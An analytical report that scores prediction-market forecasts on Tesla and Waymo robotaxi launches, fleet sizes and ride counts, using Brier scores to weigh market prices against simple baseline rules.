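Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on transport, argued in *Automated Driving on Polymarket* (2026) that many traders priced the risk that the technology would fail when they should have priced the risk that regulators would block it. As a result, he wrote, they consistently overestimated what Tesla would deliver in the near term. His first example was the California contract, then at 17%.

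A trader on Manifold pointed out that Tesla still needed several state permits to remove the drivers from its Bay Area cars. The price of Polymarket's California contract fell to 13% in May, to 11% on 18 May according to Orrery's *Will Tesla launch robotaxis in California by June 30?*, and to 5–6% in mid-June. The available record doesn't include Polymarket's settlement, but the Bay Area cars still had drivers in November.

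Even so, the 17% price suggests that traders had taken permits into account. In late February, they put the chance of unsupervised FSD anywhere by the end of June at 71%. If that is a fair measure of technical readiness, the 17% price for California implies that they gave Tesla about a 24% chance of clearing the state's additional hurdles (17 ÷ 71). This figure is rough because the two prices are about six weeks apart and the markets' rules differ. Polymarket also named state regulation on its page as the main reason for the low odds.

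Part of the 17% may have come from loose wording. The California market's rules required only a service without "a human driver actively controlling the vehicle", and a trader could argue that a person supervising FSD from the driver's seat isn't actively controlling the car. The market was also thin. Orrery recorded a fall of 41 points within one hour on 15 May, and only $6,300 in standing offers three days later.

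Miller's argument fits Texas less well. Tesla chose Austin partly because Texas regulated self-driving cars lightly, yet it kept monitors in every car there until January 2026. Less than two weeks before the launch, Fortune quoted Musk as saying that Tesla was being "super paranoid about safety" and that the date could shift. Permits were not the main problem in Texas, so the traders who gave unsupervised FSD high odds for 2025 were too optimistic about the technology or about how soon Tesla would trust it.

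Florida also regulates driverless cars lightly, and Musk's July 2025 expansion plan included it, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026). Yet Tesla did not open in Miami until summer 2026. Regulation can explain why none of Tesla's eight driverless cities was in California, but not most of the delay in Texas and Florida. So Miller's diagnosis fits the contract he chose better than Tesla markets in general.

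### Scoring the prices

A fair test would score every settled contract the same number of days before its deadline, such as 90. That can't be done here because none of the contracts with a price near 90 days has a recorded result. One of these is Manifold's *Will Tesla achieve unsupervised FSD in 2025?*, which covered owners' cars in both Texas and California. Its creator said that a single street in each state would be enough for Yes. The contract was priced at 13% in mid-September 2025 and 10% in December.

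The table shows the scores that the surviving prices would earn under each possible result.

| Contract | Price | Days before deadline | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless service by July 2025 (Polymarket) | Under 33% | 31 | No | Under 0.11 |
| Driverless ride-hailing in 2025 (Manifold) | 45% | 151 | No | 0.20 |
| Public release in 2025 (Kalshi) | 80% | About 120 | No record | 0.04 if Yes, 0.64 if No |
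| Owners' cars in 2025 (Manifold) | 13% | 109 | No record | 0.76 if Yes, 0.02 if No |
| Unsupervised FSD by March 2026 (Polymarket) | 29% | 78 | No record | 0.50 if Yes, 0.08 if No |
| Unsupervised FSD by June 2026 (Polymarket) | 44% | 169 | No record | 0.31 if Yes, 0.19 if No |
| California by June 2026 (Polymarket) | 17% | About 84 | No record | 0.69 if Yes, 0.03 if No |

Two simple rules don't use prices, so they can be scored on more contracts. One always answers No. The other assumes Musk would keep his January 2025 promise of a June launch, and answers Yes to every deadline from June 2025 onwards. Seven Polymarket contracts and two Manifold markets have a clear outcome, if their last trades reliably indicate how they resolved. Seven of the nine ended in No. The always-No rule scores 0.22 on these nine, and the rule based on Musk's promise scores 0.78.

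Always answering No therefore did only slightly better than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25. Both misses were Polymarket driverless-service contracts that resolved Yes after the same opening to the public. The nine outcomes reflect only a few events, judged under different rules.

The market prices are harder to rank. On the two contracts with both a price and a result, their average score is at most 0.16, against 0 for always answering No and 1 for believing Musk. But both contracts settled No, so no forecast could have beaten always answering No. If the Kalshi contract, priced at 80%, were added and settled Yes, the markets would move ahead, averaging about 0.12 against 0.33 for always answering No. If it settled No, the markets would average about 0.32 and always answering No would still score 0.

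## Forecasts of scale: Waymo and Tesla cities, fleets and rides

A market on whether a robotaxi service will launch can resolve to yes with only a handful of cars. A question about scale sets a number, such as 1,000 cars or 11 cities, so a token launch can't satisfy it, but someone has to supply the count. California requires Waymo to report its rides and miles every quarter. Tesla doesn't have to, because its Bay Area cars run on the same kind of permit as a limousine company, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026).

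Whether a bet on Waymo's growth wins can also depend on whether growth is measured in miles or rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California from July to September 2026 than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides. Almost half of those miles had no passenger on board.

### Waymo's growth since 2024

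In May 2024, Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles (Meyer 2024, *How Waymo outlasted the competition and made robo-taxis a real business*). Two years later, it was giving more than 500,000 a week in 11 cities (Axios, *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*). Launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The fleet reached 4,000 vehicles in October (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

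| Date | Cities | Vehicles | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 3 | 250 in San Francisco alone | 50,000 |
| June 2026 | 11 | 3,500 | Over 500,000 |
| September 2026 | 14 | At least 3,800 | 357,000 in California alone |
| October 2026 | 15, counting Las Vegas | 4,000 | No figure |

These figures go out of date quickly. Axios first published 250,000 weekly rides and 1,500 vehicles, then corrected both to the numbers in the table. A Manifold trader also used 1,500 for Waymo's fleet, until another trader pointed out that the fleet had about 2,500 vehicles the previous November.

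Growing tenfold in 25 months means doubling about every seven and a half months. Growth in California has since been slower. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, and Hubbard calculates that its California rides fell from 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August. They rose to 357,000 in September, 13% above June. At the earlier national pace, they would have risen by about 32%.

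Waymo has not published a national ride figure for the autumn. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, estimated four million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, by scaling up 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area. But The Road to Autonomy reported almost the same number of rides, 1.37 million, for all of California in June, so Herger's national estimate is probably much too high. California had about 55% of Waymo's cars in September and up to 63% of its rides in June. Dividing California's 357,000 weekly rides in September by those shares gives roughly 570,000 to 650,000 a week nationwide.

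### Waymo's targets

Waymo has a better record than Tesla of launching in cities on schedule, though its larger targets for 2026 look out of reach. Waymo (2025) announced in July 2025 that it would start service in Dallas the following year. Rides began in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in February 2026. The launch was part of a plan to start service in more than 20 cities that year, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026).

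| Target | Deadline | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Service in Dallas | End of 2026 | Started in February |
| Service started in more than 20 cities | End of 2026 | 10 by late October |
| 8,000 vehicles | End of 2026 | 4,000 in October |
| A million rides a week | End of 2026 | Roughly 570,000 to 650,000 in September |
| 20,000 vehicles | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

*Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) attributes the two vehicle targets to people familiar with Waymo's plans, so they are less firm than a public promise. Waymo added about 500 cars between June and October. To reach 8,000 by the end of December, it would have to add 4,000 in ten weeks.

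Daniel Reeves, who created the Level 4 market, cited the million-ride projection on Manifold in spring 2026. It was plausible, since Waymo would have ended the year at about 900,000 rides a week if rides had kept doubling every seven and a half months. But in June each Waymo car averaged about 143 rides a week. At that rate, a million rides a week would take around 7,000 cars. With 4,000 cars, each would have to average 250 rides a week.

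### What traders expected of Waymo

In mid-May 2026, Polymarket's *Which cities will Waymo launch in by June 30?* showed a 93% chance for Nashville and 82% for Dallas. Denver was at 10%, Las Vegas at 9%, New York at 6%, London at 4%, and Washington and Detroit at 3% each. Waymo opened in none of these last six cities by the deadline. If Polymarket settled them all as No, their average Brier score was about 0.004. That score is excellent, but No was easy to predict with six weeks left and no launch announced.

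The Dallas contract is harder to score because it required a launch open to the general public and excluded "invite-only service". Waymo had been carrying passengers there since February but was admitting them gradually. It opened the service to everyone on 4 August, five weeks after the deadline (Waymo, 2026). On a strict reading, the contract should have resolved No, and the 82% price would score 0.67. If Polymarket counted the gradual rollout as public, the price would score 0.03. No record is available of how the contract settled.

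The same wording affected a contract on the number of cities. In mid-May, traders on Polymarket's *How many cities will Waymo operate in by June 30?* gave a 37% chance to exactly 11 and 18% to 12 or more. Waymo was running in 11 cities by June, but Houston, which The Road to Autonomy described as its tenth public market, didn't open to everyone until August. Dallas also opened after the deadline, so at most eight cities were fully public on 30 June. Traders had given eight or fewer only a 26% chance, and in early June Struct recorded "exactly eight" trading at between 2 and 18 cents.

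Traders may also have been too optimistic about the rest of the year. On 29 July, Orrery's *Will Waymo operate in 12-15 cities on December 31 2026?* priced that range at 11%, while the ranges from 16 cities upward totalled 79%. In October Waymo (2026) dropped the remaining restrictions in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the number of fully public cities to about 13. Including Denver and Las Vegas, where Waymo was admitting riders gradually, makes 15. Unless Waymo opens more cities in December, the range priced at 11% will be correct on either count. Waymo's goal of more than 20 launches may have raised traders' forecasts, as Musk's dates did for Tesla.

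These prices came from very little trading. Traders had put $937 in total into the contract on 12 to 15 cities, including $15 in the previous day. Accrue's *Which cities will Waymo launch in by June 30?* gives a total of $239,000 for all nine city contracts, about a fiftieth of the $11.9 million that traders put into the single Polymarket contract on a Tesla launch by June 2025. Waymo was giving far more driverless rides, but traders bet far more on Tesla, so most of the evidence on how well markets forecast robotaxis is about Tesla.

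### Counting Tesla's cars and miles

Axios reported that Texas listed 69 Tesla robotaxis in June 2026, up from 42 two weeks earlier. Hale (2026) reported in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that the state listed 1,107 Cybercabs by late November, of which riders had logged only 518. Tesla maintains its own entries on the state list, and a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers.

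Robotaxi Tracker uses riders' sightings and public data to count cars in service. Manifold traders argued at length about its accuracy. One noted that the site had found 139 of about 200 Waymos in Austin and 67 of roughly 1,000 in the Bay Area. The trader concluded that it must be missing many Teslas too, especially since they are harder to spot than Waymos, which have sensors on the roof. Tesla had registered 1,655 vehicles and 798 drivers for its Bay Area service by December 2025, and the trader put its active fleet at more than 1,000.

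Reeves replied that the site tied its estimates to Tesla's official figures and filled in the gaps between them, so the estimates shouldn't be systematically low. He thought the mileage estimates were more likely to be too high, because some Austin trips, including those on highways, still had a human in the driver's seat.

The trader was right that sightings miss cars, but correcting for this adds few cars in Austin. If the site found 70% of Teslas in Austin, as it did with Waymos, its count of 45 in early 2026 would imply about 64, still far below the 500 Musk had forecast for the city. The correction could be much larger in the Bay Area, but it matters less there because the cars had human drivers.

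Undercounting could also explain much of the Cybercab gap. Tesla registered 285 of the 1,107 cars on 26 November, three days before Hale's article. Riders had logged 63% of the other 822, close to the share of Waymos found in Austin.

Tesla's mileage is just as hard to interpret. Kothari notes that its reported 10 million miles may include testing before the paid service began, as well as supervised rides. If all 10 million were unsupervised, the fleet must have averaged about 100,000 miles a day since passing its first million around the start of September, compared with about 15,000 a day in August. A fast-growing fleet could perhaps do that, but it seems more likely that the total includes some supervised driving. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone from July to September, an average of about 11 million a month, which is more than Tesla's entire reported total.

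### Manifold's ladder on Tesla's fleet

Manifold's *Will Tesla have a fleet of at least N robotaxis actively operating* has a ladder of fleet sizes for the end of 2026 instead of deadlines. A car counts if it gives at least one autonomous ride a week to someone other than its owner. A safety monitor is allowed, but nobody can be in the driver's seat. These were the prices around December 2025:

| Fleet size at the end of 2026 | Implied probability |
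|---|---|
| At least 100 | 89% |
| At least 500 | 73% |
| At least 1,000 | 53% |
| At least 10,000 | 15% |
| At least 100,000 | 6% |
| At least 1,000,000 | 2% |

The prices imply a 38% chance of between 1,000 and 10,000 cars, and a median just above 1,000. The average is much less useful, because a 2% chance of a million cars alone adds 20,000 to it.

The median forecast looks very accurate a year later. Robotaxi Tracker counted more than 1,300 Teslas in early December 2026, but that includes Bay Area cars with drivers, which Manifold's rules exclude. Sightings from early 2026 suggest there were about 350 of these. If that number hasn't changed, Tesla has about 950 qualifying cars, just short of 1,000. The 1,107 registered Cybercabs would put Tesla over that mark if enough of them carry passengers every week. Traders were least sure about the 1,000-car threshold in 2025, and it may also be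 the hardest to resolve.

Forecasts for the other five thresholds would have an average Brier score of about 0.02 if the fleet stays near its current size. That is a strong result for forecasts made a year ahead, but the upper thresholds are so far apart that traders only had to get the order of magnitude right. Only 64 people had traded in the market.

### Tesla against Waymo

Manifold's market *Tesla has more fully autonomous rides than Waymo in 2026?* stood at 27% in February 2026 and had fallen to 13% by May. Its creator, Manifold co-founder James Grugett, had offered to buy 150,000 mana of Yes at 50%. He expected millions of rides in privately owned Teslas, which count under the market's rules as long as nobody in the car is monitoring the drive and ready to intervene.

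Grugett was both a bettor and the judge. He first counted an owner's coast-to-coast trip, then reversed that decision when a trader pointed out that the person at the wheel had to pay attention. He was also inclined to count most of the monitored rides in Austin because the monitors had rarely stepped in.

By autumn, none of this could plausibly change the result. Waymo gave more than eight million rides in California from April to September. Even if Tesla had carried passengers for all of its 10 million miles, and its trips had matched Waymo's recent average of 4.25 miles, it would have given about 2.4 million rides since its service began. Privately owned cars could not make up the difference while they ran only the supervised software. If the market resolves No, the February price will score 0.07 and the May price 0.02.

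Metaculus users also gave Tesla poor odds against Waymo in the short run. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) concerns a wager on the two companies' progress, with a result due in March 2027. Users put the chance that Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI sceptic, would win at 65.6% when eight people had forecast and 89.7% when 58 had. Converting these odds into a forecast of cars or rides would require the terms of the bet.

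Forecasters were much more optimistic about Tesla over a longer period. In August 2026, forecasters in Metaculus' *Long Bets* series gave a 56% chance that Tesla would be the first company with a million Level 4 cars able to use over 90% of public roads in the contiguous United States by January 2037. The forecast had been 60% around the time of the Austin launch, so it barely changed over a year of missed deadlines followed by rapid expansion. The short-term and long-term forecasts are compatible, since Tesla can trail Waymo in rides today and still be better placed to build a million cars.

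### States and cities

In June, thinly traded Kalshi contracts on which states Tesla would reach in 2026 stood at 74% for Florida and 58% for Arizona. Tesla opened in Miami in July but had not reached Arizona by early December. If the Arizona contract resolves No, the June price will have a Brier score of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

*In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate a commercial ride-hailing* (2025), a question on the free forecasting site Good Judgment Open, was about the end of 2025. Forecasters gave a 57% chance to "2 or 3", which was correct, 24% to one area, 11% to four or more and 8% to none. They were right to be more cautious than Musk, who was still predicting eight to ten that October. But 57% was low for a final forecast, since anyone could have checked by then that Tesla was operating in Austin and the Bay Area. Some of the 32 participants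 had probably not updated their answers.

The correct answer also depended on Good Judgment Open's generous rule that cars with safety drivers qualified, which meant the Bay Area counted. A senior official at California's utilities regulator said in March 2026 that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state. By that standard, the answer would have been one at most.

Barnett (2020), in *Longbets series*, asked on Metaculus whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by 27 May 2024. The question came close to resolving Yes, but none were available by then, and it resolved No with a final forecast of 1%. That forecast is almost no evidence of foresight, because forecasters near the deadline could see that no service existed. A useful test would score their forecasts from 2020 or 2021.

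Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, opened to the public in Las Vegas on 10 September 2025, about 15 months after the deadline. It began charging for rides in August 2026. If "commercially available" means that passengers pay, the launch came more than two years after the deadline.
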